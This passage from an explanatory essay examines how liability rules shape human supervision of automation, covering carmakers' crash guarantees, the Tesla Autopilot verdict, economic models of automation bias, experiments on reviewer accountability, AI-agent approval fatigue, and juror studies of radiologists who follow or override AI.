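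Liability could still have mattered indirectly, because some of the cost comes from equipment that makes the car safe enough for Mercedes to afford being liable for its crashes. But Mercedes would have needed much of that equipment even if nobody could sue, since regulators had to approve the car and few people would buy one that crashed when they looked away.

### Ford, GM, Honda and the Chinese permits

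Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, pulled back from Level 3 before Mercedes did. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the company had shelved its Level 3 programme over high costs, technical difficulties and doubts about demand. McKinsey found that some other companies had also backed away from Level 3 because of its cost and were improving their cheaper Level 2 systems instead.

Ford plans to offer an eyes-off system on affordable electric models from 2028, and General Motors and Honda have also announced Level 3 plans. Doug Field, a senior Ford executive, told Reuters that the technology could save drivers time at low cost. If he is right, buyers will pay more for it than they paid for Drive Pilot. These companies face much the same American liability law as Mercedes, so the law alone is probably not why they plan to sell Level 3 systems while Stellantis has stopped developing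 one.

Some people in the industry worry about liability. Joel Johnson, a strategist who has worked with GM, told Reuters that eyes-off systems create cost and liability problems. Reuters also cited analysts who said carmakers are more likely to be liable for crashes at Level 3. Paul Thomas, who runs the parts supplier Bosch's North American business, questioned whether Level 3 would ever make financial sense.

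China approved its first Level 3 cars in December 2025. The permits covered one model from Changan, for congested roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand, for selected roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Companies linked to the carmakers were to run the cars, so private buyers could not switch on the feature themselves. Six months later, the trade publication Gasgoo still described commercial Level 3 driving as some way off.

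To win customers, a Chinese carmaker might accept more liability than the law requires. Shenzhen's rules for automated vehicles, in force since August 2022, make the driver liable if the car is at fault, or the owner or manager if it has no driver. Whoever pays can then seek repayment from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash, so the manufacturer pays last, as in Germany. BYD, a carmaker based in Shenzhen, has volunteered to pay much sooner.

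### BYD pays while the driver still watches

On 28 May 2026, BYD (2026) promised to pay for certain crashes while its cars drive themselves through Chinese cities. The feature, Urban Navigate on Autopilot, is a Level 2 system, so the driver must keep watching the road. BYD covers injuries, repairs to the owner's car and damage to other people's property, with no upper limit. The guarantee is free and lasts one year, and a claim does not raise the owner's insurance premium.

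Owners must pass a knowledge test in BYD's app before first using the feature, according to Gasgoo's *First Case of City Navigation Underwriting* (2026). The guarantee excludes motorway driving and simpler features such as adaptive cruise control. After a crash, the owner reports it to both the insurer and BYD and takes the car to an authorised dealer for a technical inspection. BYD pays if the inspection finds the system at fault, and otherwise the owner's normal insurance applies.

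The last condition gives BYD a lot of discretion. A Level 2 driver is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, so an inspector could attribute many crashes to either the software or the driver. The terms in BYD's announcement are less restrictive than those Gasgoo reported. BYD promises to cover accidents for which the user is legally liable, as long as the user was following regulations when operating the system, and the announcement does not mention the inspection.

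BYD was generous with the first claim. On 29 May, a day after the announcement, a Z9GT from BYD's Denza brand scraped the car in front on a city street in Shenzhen. Its owner, whom Gasgoo calls Ms Chen, said that the system had not tried to avoid the collision and that she braked as it happened. BYD agreed to pay within 24 hours. But the scrape was minor and the industry was watching. A fatal crash in which the driver had been looking at a phone would be a much better test of BYD's willingness to pay.

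Under guidance from China's police ministry and supreme court, a person using a Level 2 system is still the driver and is legally responsible for safety. BYD covers economic losses, but the customer would face any prison sentence or driving ban.

BYD's guarantee shows that a firm can accept liability and still keep a human in the loop. In terms of the clinic's comparison, BYD now bears a larger share of the losses from crashes that occur with a human present. It therefore gains less from having a driver to blame and more from the driver's attention, which it still gets for free. A carmaker in that position should want good cameras that detect when the driver looks away.

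The promise could also make drivers less attentive, though its financial effect is smaller than it looks because a Chinese driver's ordinary insurance would already pay most of the damages. BYD mainly spares the driver a higher premium, any losses above the policy's limit and the worry of a dispute. A driver who looks away may also break the compliant-use condition and lose the guarantee.

BYD says an earlier guarantee strongly affected drivers' behaviour. In July 2025 it promised to pay for accidents involving its automatic parking feature. Use of the feature then rose from 21% to 93%, according to BYD data reported in newmobility.news' *BYD pays out if its ADAS systems fail* (2026). The figures do not appear in BYD's announcement of the city guarantee. It's unclear whether they measure the share of owners who had ever tried the feature or the share of parking manoeuvres that used it.

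Electrek's *BYD will pay for crashes on its FSD competitor* also notes that BYD unlocked a more advanced version of the parking feature when it introduced the guarantee. Some of the increase may have come from better software or from the publicity, and BYD has not published a comparison with owners who got the update without the guarantee. A promise to pay plausibly makes people use automation more, but the figures do not show by how much, or whether drivers watched less closely when they used it.

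BYD benefits when drivers use its system more, because more driving produces more data for improving the software. The guarantee also helps to sell cars, but it could become expensive. PICC, a large Chinese insurer, found that crashes involving assisted driving cost an average of 47,000 yuan per vehicle in 2025, 35% more than other crashes. BYD charges 12,000 yuan for the version of its system with lidar, so an average crash would cost about as much as BYD charges for four of them.

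Rivals including Xiaomi and XPeng offer cover through insurers instead, usually with a limit on payouts, according to Internet Info Agency's *Automakers Diverge on Liability Models Amid Rise of ADAS* (2026). A month after BYD's announcement, Yinwang, which supplies Huawei's driving system, lengthened its own cover and raised the payout limit. This suggests that carmakers may now compete partly over how much liability they accept.

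### Tesla and the Miami verdict

Tesla, by contrast, sells a Level 2 system and tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for the speed and control of your vehicle at all times", whether or not Full Self-Driving is on.

| System | Must the driver watch the road? | What has the company promised to pay for? |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes Drive Pilot, Germany (paused) | No, but must take over when asked | Crashes directly caused by a fault in its technology |
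| BYD's city system, China | Yes | Crashes that its inspection attributes to the system |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving, US | Yes | Nothing beyond what the law requires |

A carmaker's manual does not determine what a jury will decide. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

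Angulo and Benavides Leon's family settled with McGee before the trial. They also sued Tesla, arguing among other things that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Mercedes had limited Drive Pilot to roads on its own map, so that system would not have switched on at the crash site. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third at fault and McGee two thirds, and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million.

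Of that sum, about $43 million was compensation, one third of the roughly $129 million at which the jury valued the victims' losses. McGee's presence therefore saved Tesla about $86 million in compensation, which is an example of the shifting effect. But the jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages for its own conduct, and did not reduce that amount for McGee's share of the fault.

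Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla asked the trial judge that same month to throw out the verdict. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a carmaker's conduct can deserve punishment even when the driver was mostly at fault. Whether Tesla's conduct met Florida's standard for punishment is a separate dispute. The attorneys general of the circuit's three states also want the verdict reversed. Failing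 that, they want punitive damages capped at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would be about $128 million if the court based it on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features not standard in the industry. It listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

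If the verdict stands, carmakers will have more reason to check that drivers using Level 2 systems are paying attention and to restrict where those systems work. Either would improve human supervision without requiring the carmaker to accept liability in advance. If Tesla wins outright, carmakers will see a warning in the manual and the driver's inattention as a much better defense against liability.

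### Cheaper insurance for automated miles

Motor insurers can also encourage drivers to hand over control to the car. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate per mile when Full Self-Driving was on, starting in Arizona and then Oregon. The car's data shows whether a person or the software was driving.

Suppose a driver normally pays 6 cents a mile, an invented rate, and drives 10,000 miles a year. If the software drives half of those miles at 3 cents, the driver saves $150. Lemonade's discount and BYD's guarantee both reward people for using the system, but only the guarantee makes the carmaker pay. Lemonade still covers the driver's liability, and the driver must still watch the road.

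A discount of this kind is a sign that an insurer expects fewer or cheaper crashes when a human supervises the software. It doesn't show that the software would be as safe alone. If drivers respond to the lower price by using the system more and watching it less, the insurer's old figures may no longer apply. PICC's higher average losses do not contradict Lemonade's pricing, because assisted cars could have fewer but more expensive crashes.

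### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of firms removing the human and keeping the liability. Alphabet's Waymo runs Level 4 cars, which drive themselves within set areas and don't need a passenger to take over. Waymo develops the software and operates the service. If one of its cars causes a crash, the company has no driver to share the fault with and can't easily blame a passenger.

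Wages help to explain why Waymo has removed the driver while Mercedes has gone back to asking the driver to watch. A taxi driver costs money on every trip, but a private motorist supervises for free, so a carmaker saves no wages by releasing one from that task. If liability alone were enough to keep humans in place, taxi firms would be among the last to remove them.

Waymo also has evidence that removing the driver need not increase its liability. In 2024, researchers from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. The injury figure is based on only two claims, and Waymo had an interest in the result, but the gap is large. If it holds, using human drivers would increase Waymo's liability as well as its wage bill.

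Other people on the road can still share the fault. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The first driver fled. The taxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise settled with her. Even if a court had assigned part of the blame to the first driver, she could not have collected from someone nobody had found.

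A human driver in the Cruise taxi might have noticed that someone was underneath. Damages were only part of Cruise's loss. California suspended its permit, and GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. For a company with one fleet and one set of software, a single bad decision can put every car out of service, and that risk is a stronger reason for care than the damages from most crashes.

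Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021, but requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch off the automated driving (Library of Congress, 2021). The supervisor can work remotely. According to CMS, the supervisor is not legally a driver, and so is not presumed to be at fault as a driver would be, but can still be liable for negligence. The vehicle's holder remains strictly liable. A company running driverless taxis in Germany therefore has to employ someone to supervise them, but can't expect that person to take over much of its liability.

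### Britain's immunity for users

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car's self-driving feature if it meets a legal safety test. While the feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", commits no offence if the car drives illegally, for example by running a red light. The company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator instead, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation.

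The immunity has limits. The user must stay fit to drive and is still responsible for things like insurance and children's seat belts. If the car asks the user to take over and the time allowed runs out, the user becomes responsible for the driving again. The Act would not have helped Uber's driver in Tempe, because her job was to watch an experimental car.

The immunity applies only to criminal prosecution. An earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs who pays damages. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must first compensate the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. The insurer doesn't have to pay the person in charge of the car if the accident happened wholly because that person carelessly let the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate to do so.

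These rules make it harder for a carmaker to shift blame for its system's failures onto the driver, but only once the system is authorised. A company that does not want this responsibility can sell similar software as driver assistance, and the buyer is then still legally the driver. Strict rules for self-driving cars could therefore keep more people supervising, whether or not they do it well. Mercedes has made a similar move from Level 3 to Level 2, though apparently for other reasons.

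The 2024 Act partly anticipates this by making it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself without monitoring. China's industry ministry likewise banned exaggerated advertising for assisted driving in 2025, after companies promoted systems as "L2.999". The British government says it aims to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so carmakers have not yet had to choose between accepting responsibility under it and leaving the driver in charge.

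## Whether people who bear liability review more carefully

BYD pays for some crashes but still depends on its customers to watch the road, just as a hospital that pays for missed tumours depends on its radiologists to look at the scans. Liability should give reviewers a reason to look for errors, but it may not help much if they trust the machine too much, are too tired to concentrate, or can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

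### How hard a liable user checks

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, built an economic model of software that advises a person who makes the final decision. The maker sets the software's price and its accuracy q, the chance that a prediction is right. The user decides whether to buy it, sees the prediction and chooses how much effort to put into her own judgment. If a wrong decision does harm, the user bears a share α of the loss and the maker bears the rest.

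In the medical example, the software predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor tries to work out whether intensive treatment would benefit this patient. Cancer is the "good" state in the model because treatment may then help. If the patient has cancer, treatment helps with probability v and otherwise does nothing. If the patient doesn't have cancer, treatment causes harm c. The doctor's effort e, from 0 to 1, is the probability that she finds out whether treatment would work. When the software predicts cancer, she treats the patient unless she has learned that treatment would be useless. When it predicts no cancer, she makes no effort and doesn't treat.

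The doctor in this model never rereads the scan. When the software wrongly predicts cancer, she can spare the patient only by finding a separate reason not to treat, which happens with probability (1 − v)e. After a prediction of cancer, the expected harm is therefore

(1 − q)(1 − (1 − v)e)c

The doctor doesn't necessarily know q. She acts on q̃, the accuracy she believes the software has. She chooses e to minimise her share of the harm she expects plus the cost of her effort, c_H(e). A little more effort reduces her expected liability by α(1 − q̃)(1 − v)c for each unit of e, so she stops where that saving equals the cost of one more unit:

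α(1 − q̃)(1 − v)c = c_H'(e)

Three results follow. The user's effort rises with her share of liability, and she makes none if she bears no liability. Her effort falls as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to pay for. She will also pay less for the software if she will bear more of the liability. Without the software she would bear the whole cost of her mistakes, so part of what she is buying is the maker's contribution to that cost.

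To illustrate with invented numbers, let c be 100, v be 0.5, α be 1 and the cost of effort be 5e², so that the marginal cost of effort is 10e. The condition becomes 50(1 − q̃) = 10e, or e = 5(1 − q̃). This formula works only when the believed accuracy, q̃, is at least 0.8, because e can't exceed 1.

| Invented case | True accuracy | Believed accuracy | User's share | Effort | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
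| User judges accuracy correctly | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| User bears half the harm | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.75 |
| User is overconfident in the software | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.2 | 9.0 |
| User is tired, so effort costs four times as much | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.125 | 9.4 |
| Better software | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.98 |

Lower effort isn't always a bad sign. The user of the better software hardly checks at all, and her patients are much safer. The overconfident user, however, checks too little because she underestimates how common errors are. Liability is a weak remedy for that because she already bears all the harm, and a court would have to charge her 2.5 times the harm to bring her effort back to 0.5. It would have to charge the tired user four times the harm.

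### When the maker should share the bill

Obidzinski and Oytana find that if users judge the software's accuracy correctly, the best rule makes the user pay for all the harm. She then weighs the full harm against her effort. The maker also invests the right amount in accuracy, even though nobody can sue it, because it is a monopolist and can charge whatever the software is worth to the user. When better accuracy saves her a dollar of liability, the maker can raise the price by a dollar.

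*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a rougher version of the same mechanism under Section 1557, a US rule against discrimination in health care. Physicians can be liable under the rule if they rely on software that works worse for disadvantaged patients. In the model, as that liability rises, physicians at first use the software less for those patients. Past a threshold, the software's maker invests in accuracy for them to win the physicians back. Moderate liability could therefore reduce use of the software for these patients without making it more accurate.

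Overconfident users pay for the accuracy they believe the software has, so its price no longer reflects its safety. If a one-point improvement in accuracy convinces users that the software has improved by two points, the maker can charge for both and will spend too much on accuracy. If users barely notice improvements, it will spend too little. Holding the maker liable for part of the actual harm ties its decisions to the software's true accuracy.

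The drawback is that the user now pays less and so checks less. In the example, halving the overconfident user's share would cut her effort from 0.2 to 0.1. Obidzinski and Oytana show that her effort could still rise on balance if the maker had been overspending on accuracy. Sharing the liability then leads the maker to sell slightly less accurate software, which users check more. They give a mathematical condition under which sharing is an improvement, but don't estimate how often real products meet it. When users are overconfident, no division of liability gets both accuracy and effort right, except in a special case.

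They also find that the effect working through the user's effort tends to be stronger when the software is very reliable. This effect depends on the percentage by which the user underestimates the error rate. In the example, she believes that 4% of predictions are wrong when 10% are, so she underestimates errors by 60%. A user who thinks a 99% accurate program is 99.9% accurate underestimates errors by 90%, though her accuracy estimate is off by only 0.9 percentage points.

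Some users instead trust good software too little. In that case, the model predicts that they will put in too much effort, and a liability rule that encourages more checking would make the problem worse.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, the same user buys the software, reviews its output and is the defendant if harm occurs. In a hospital, the employer buys the software and usually pays the damages, while a salaried doctor does the reviewing. The doctor may pay almost none of the damages herself. For the hospital's liability to motivate her to review carefully, the hospital has to supervise her, discipline her or give her a reasonable workload.

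The model also compares a person with software to a person without it, but leaves out software working alone. To add that option, suppose each unit is worth $1,000, so that a harmful error costs $100,000. At an accuracy of 0.90, software alone causes $10,000 of expected harm for each prediction of cancer. With the doctor, harm and effort together cost $8,750, so her review is worth $1,250. At an accuracy of 0.99, the figures are $1,000 and $987.50, so her review is worth $12.50. If it also costs the hospital $20 to have her there, the hospital has a financial reason to remove her.

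The software has become ten times less likely to err, but the value of reviewing it has fallen a hundredfold, because there are fewer errors to catch and the doctor makes less effort to catch each one. The exact ratio depends on how fast the burden of extra effort is assumed to grow, but the two effects compound for any reviewer who cuts back as the software improves. Reviewers who are worth paying for now could therefore be nearly worthless to a firm a few software versions later.

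The model also simplifies the user's decision by barring her from treating a patient when the software predicts no cancer. She can therefore never catch a missed tumour, the error that worries radiologists most. This matters little for the results about motive, but it means the model can't separate liability's effect on missed tumours from its effect on false alarms.

### Making the manufacturer pay when nobody was careless

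Guerra and colleagues propose a different way to divide accident losses, which they call manufacturer residual liability. A robot's operator pays if the operator's carelessness caused the accident. A careless victim bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot was defective.

The last part covers accidents that product liability tends to miss. *Liability for Robots* (2021), an earlier draft of the proposal, gives the example of a self-driving car that has no information about teenagers racing on a particular street at weekends. A court would probably not call that a defect. Yet the manufacturer could reduce such accidents, for instance by having its cars share the information they collect about dangerous places.

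In the clinic example from the first section, a $20 review cuts expected harm from $100 to $50 a scan. Under the rule, a clinic that skipped the review would be careless and would bear the whole $100. If it pays for the review, it owes nothing more, and the software's maker bears the remaining $50. The clinic therefore has a reason to review, and the maker has a reason to improve the software.

As a side effect, a clinic that takes care has no reason to limit how often it uses the software, because it owes nothing for accidents. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the maker charge for each use. If the fee were $50 a scan, the clinic would pay $70 in total, the same as if it were liable for all the harm. The maker would still gain from better software, because it could lower the fee and win customers.

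Manufacturers would also build machines that record what operators do, because they escape liability if they can prove that the operator was careless. BYD's technical inspection under its guarantee has a similar purpose. Obidzinski and Oytana emphasise that a court can't observe how hard someone thought about a decision, and records of what operators do could help with this problem. A court could learn from a log that a doctor never opened an image, but not whether a doctor who had the image open for 20 seconds was paying attention.

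That gap matters because the rule works only if courts can recognise carelessness. If a court accepts a glance as reasonable care, the maker pays for errors that a proper review would have caught. If it demands more vigilance than people can sustain, operators will keep falling short of the standard, and the maker will pay for few of its machine's errors. The formal model avoids this problem because every operator in it meets the standard. In practice, a manufacturer could profit by selling machines that need a human operator who is easy to find at fault, which is another example of the moral crumple zone. The rule doesn't cover robots that work without an operator, so we can infer little from it about whether firms would remove one.

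### Knowing when to be careful

In *Automatorts*, Talley (2019) models the period when self-driving cars share the road with human drivers and pedestrians. In the model, the car avoids every accident in situations its designers anticipated and does nothing useful in other situations, and its maker decides how many situations to cover. The car never chooses how careful to be at a given moment, so a court can judge only the design.

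If victims can't sue, the maker spends nothing on covering more situations. If the maker must always pay, pedestrians have no financial reason to take care, and the maker overspends to make up for their lack of care. (The model leaves out that real pedestrians also prefer not to be hit, because it treats money as fully making up for an injury.) Courts do better if they make the maker pay only when the design falls short of a standard, or make it pay unless the victim was careless. Under both rules, Talley would increase the damages, because a better design also lets pedestrians take less care, a benefit the maker would otherwise ignore.

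In Talley's model, how careful pedestrians should be depends on what they know about the car. If they can tell that it will handle a situation, they needn't take any care. If they can tell that it won't, they should usually be more careful than with a human driver, who would take some care too. If they can't tell, they have to choose a level of care in between, which will be too high in some situations and too low in others.

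Talley leaves cars with human monitors, such as Uber's test car in Tempe, for later work. But someone reviewing software has much the same difficulty as his pedestrian. Her effort is best spent on the cases that the software handles badly, and she may not know which those are. One remedy is software that withholds a prediction when the prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians, who judged three cases unaided and then six with AI input. It randomly assigned them to software that showed every prediction or software that withheld some. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but it also led clinicians to miss more conditions that patients had.

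### What accountability has done in experiments

Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to make some reviewers pay for the harm they let through and compare them with reviewers who pay nothing. Researchers have used milder substitutes, such as offering small bonuses or requiring people to explain their decisions afterwards.

Psychologists first studied this question with cockpit computers, and their results were mixed. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to justify their performance. The warning made no clear difference, although pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people doing a simpler computer task showed less automation bias if they had to answer for their overall performance or the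 accuracy of their decisions. The pilots may have had little room to improve because professional pilots already expect to answer for mistakes.

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a recent set of experiments that used financial incentives, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult an AI assistant that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of unaided people when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

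The third experiment, with 450 people, offered half of them a 20-cent bonus and immediately told that half whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, these people rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. That is a large effect for a small bonus, and it supports the view that people check more when they have something to lose from errors, but they still accepted most of the faulty advice. In the model, the bonus works like a larger α, while the feedback corrects an inflated q̃. Because the same people received both, the experiment can't show which did more. A liable doctor gets little such feedback, because she may not hear about a missed tumour for years.

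The effort of checking matters as well as the reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected labels suggested by an AI system. They left more errors in place when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI favourably. The first finding fits c_H in the model, and the second fits q̃.

Some of the automation bias in published experiments may arise because participants had nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that didn't. In five of the nine, the participants were workers hired through Amazon's online marketplace, who earn more by finishing quickly. They did unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. In all four studies that found no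 bias, experts did tasks like their ordinary work. The survey suggests that a lack of incentive explains much of the difference. That is plausible, but experts are also better at spotting errors in familiar tasks, so the comparison can't separate the effect of incentives from the effect of skill.

Accountability can also lead people to make worse decisions if they have to answer for how a decision looks. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models workers whose evaluators can see how much the workers rely on AI and mark them down for it. The workers then override the AI even when they are unsure and following it would make them more accurate. A doctor who fears that a jury will dislike her for deferring to a machine could behave the same way.

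### Errors that reviewers can't see

A reviewer who wants to avoid a lawsuit may still be unable to find a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

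| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers did much better when the suggestions were wrong, although they still rated more than half of those mammograms incorrectly. Their better performance suggests that skill matters. Greater fear of being sued probably doesn't explain it, because no patient's care depended on the experiment. For the same reason, the experiment may understate how well radiologists check at work.

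*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports a similar pattern among 223 health professionals, who were less accurate when the AI was wrong than when they worked without it. It also finds that people defer to the AI more as its answers become harder to verify. The AI's explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Making doctors liable should therefore achieve little where the AI's answers are hard to check.

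People seem to resist bad advice better if they form a view first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour before seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then moved their estimate to the AI's side of an important threshold. They corrected an error in 29 cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public also answered before seeing the AI's answer. The paper reports automation bias rates below 10% for both groups.

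These rates aren't directly comparable with the mammography results, though they look far better. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including many where the AI gave no wrong advice. Time pressure did not make the pathology experts switch to wrong answers more often, but it seemed to make their errors larger, so workload is still a concern.

Capable reviewers can catch many AI errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, an AI system for medical reasoning. The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant inventions, such as a feature that did not appear in the patient's heart scan. They usually identified these errors, and their assessments with AMIE contained fewer errors overall. The true rate of inventions may be higher than 6.5%, because the cardiologists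 could report only those they noticed. A cardiologist can check an invented feature against the patient's records, but a radiologist who doubts a cancer score may have only her own reading of the image to check it against.

When a reviewer misses an error, courts have trouble telling whether the reviewer was unwilling or unable to catch it. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that a single bad decision rarely proves that this bias caused it. A doctor who agrees with a wrong reading may have deferred to the software or may have checked carefully and made the same mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, such as the time spent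 on each decision.

Laux and Ruschemeier also list accountability as only one of many causes of automation bias, along with tiredness, training, workload and screen design. The software's maker controls the screen design, and the organisation using the software controls workload and training. The reviewer controls very few of these factors, so making her liable may improve her attention for a while but can't give her more time or a clearer display. Making her employer or the software's maker liable could lead them to provide these, if better review would save them more than it costs.

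### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, bring this problem to many people who never thought of themselves as reviewers. An agent that writes software may ask its user for permission before it edits a file, runs a command or connects to another service. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users become so used to approving these requests that they stop paying attention to them.

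The user is fully in the loop, since the agent can't act until she approves. But to review its work properly, she would have to keep track of its plan, the tools it uses and the changes it has already made, while it produces new material faster than she can read it. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

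As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent asks for 300 approvals a day and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take ten hours, which someone with an eight-hour workday cannot do under any liability rule. A user who is liable for every error could refuse to use the agent, or could check the requests that look most dangerous and approve the rest without a proper check. If her employer expects her to use the agent, she has only the second option.

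Fatigue and lost skill can also make a reviewer worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of Polish doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so some other change in those clinics may explain the drop, but the result is worrying for any firm that expects its staff to catch a machine's errors after years of relying on it.

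Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could produce agents that sound more confident, which would make the next round of review worse. This argument is hypothetical, and their paper reports no experiment of its own.

An individual user can't carry out most of the proposed remedies. A developer can set limits on what the agent may do without permission, so that it asks less often about harmless steps, and can group related steps into a single request. If that cut the 300 approvals to 30, at four minutes each, the user could check them all in two hours. An employer can require breaks, rotate people between tasks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding reviewers for the number of items they approve. The reviewer should not benefit from the approval, although the user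 of an agent nearly always does.

They also suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each decision while approving just as many. A firm that does this learns when its reviewers have stopped reviewing, but it also creates a record that an injured person's lawyer could use against it. Liability could therefore discourage a firm from collecting information it needs, unless courts hold missing records against it, as the English court did in *Keefe*.

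## How jurors judge a person who follows or overrides a machine

When a reviewer misses an error and the injured person sues, an American jury may have to decide whether the reviewer was careless. The jurors will often learn what the software recommended. If they judge a doctor more harshly for overriding a correct recommendation than for following an incorrect one, doctors have a reason to follow the software even when they disagree with it. If jurors forgive a doctor who clearly did her own checking, human review protects the clinic even when the doctor misses an error. Froomkin and colleagues expected jurors to be harsher on overriding. Few negligence cases have involved medical AI, so researchers have tested how jurors might respond by asking members of the public to judge hypothetical cases.

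### A missed bleed and a missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues (2025) asked US adults to judge a radiologist being sued over a missed brain bleed (652 people) or a missed lung cancer (682 people). Each person read one of five versions of the case, chosen at random, and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version.

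| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI caught it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The share of jurors who sided against the radiologist was higher when she overrode correct software than when she used no AI, by about 17 percentage points in the bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. Agreeing with wrong software did not clearly protect her, since the differences from the no-AI version could easily be due to chance. A clinic that pays for its doctors' mistakes should therefore expect AI to make some of the remaining misses harder to defend, even if it makes misses rarer.

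Disclosing the software's error rates changed the bleed result a lot. If half of the software's flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one without looking will be right half the time, so a wrong dismissal looks less careless. The other disclosure, a 1% error rate, is harder to explain because it helped the radiologist even though it makes the software sound good. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that any reminder of the software's fallibility makes people more tolerant of human error. Participants may also have reasoned that a bleed must be hard to see if such reliable software missed it. In the cancer case, the disclosures moved opinion by only 6 or 7 points, which could be chance with about 136 people in each group.

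Brian Sheppard, a co-author, told AJMC that simple figures such as false positive rates can strongly influence how jurors see liability. A clinic that measures its software's errors would then have evidence to help defend a doctor who overrode it, but the same figures could be used against a clinic that had let the software work alone.

The penalty for overriding is milder than in the earlier invented example, where the radiologist had to be about 91% sure the software was wrong before she would override it. In the bleed case, she would have a 72.9% chance of losing after a wrong override and a 50% chance after wrongly agreeing, so she would need to be only about 59% sure.

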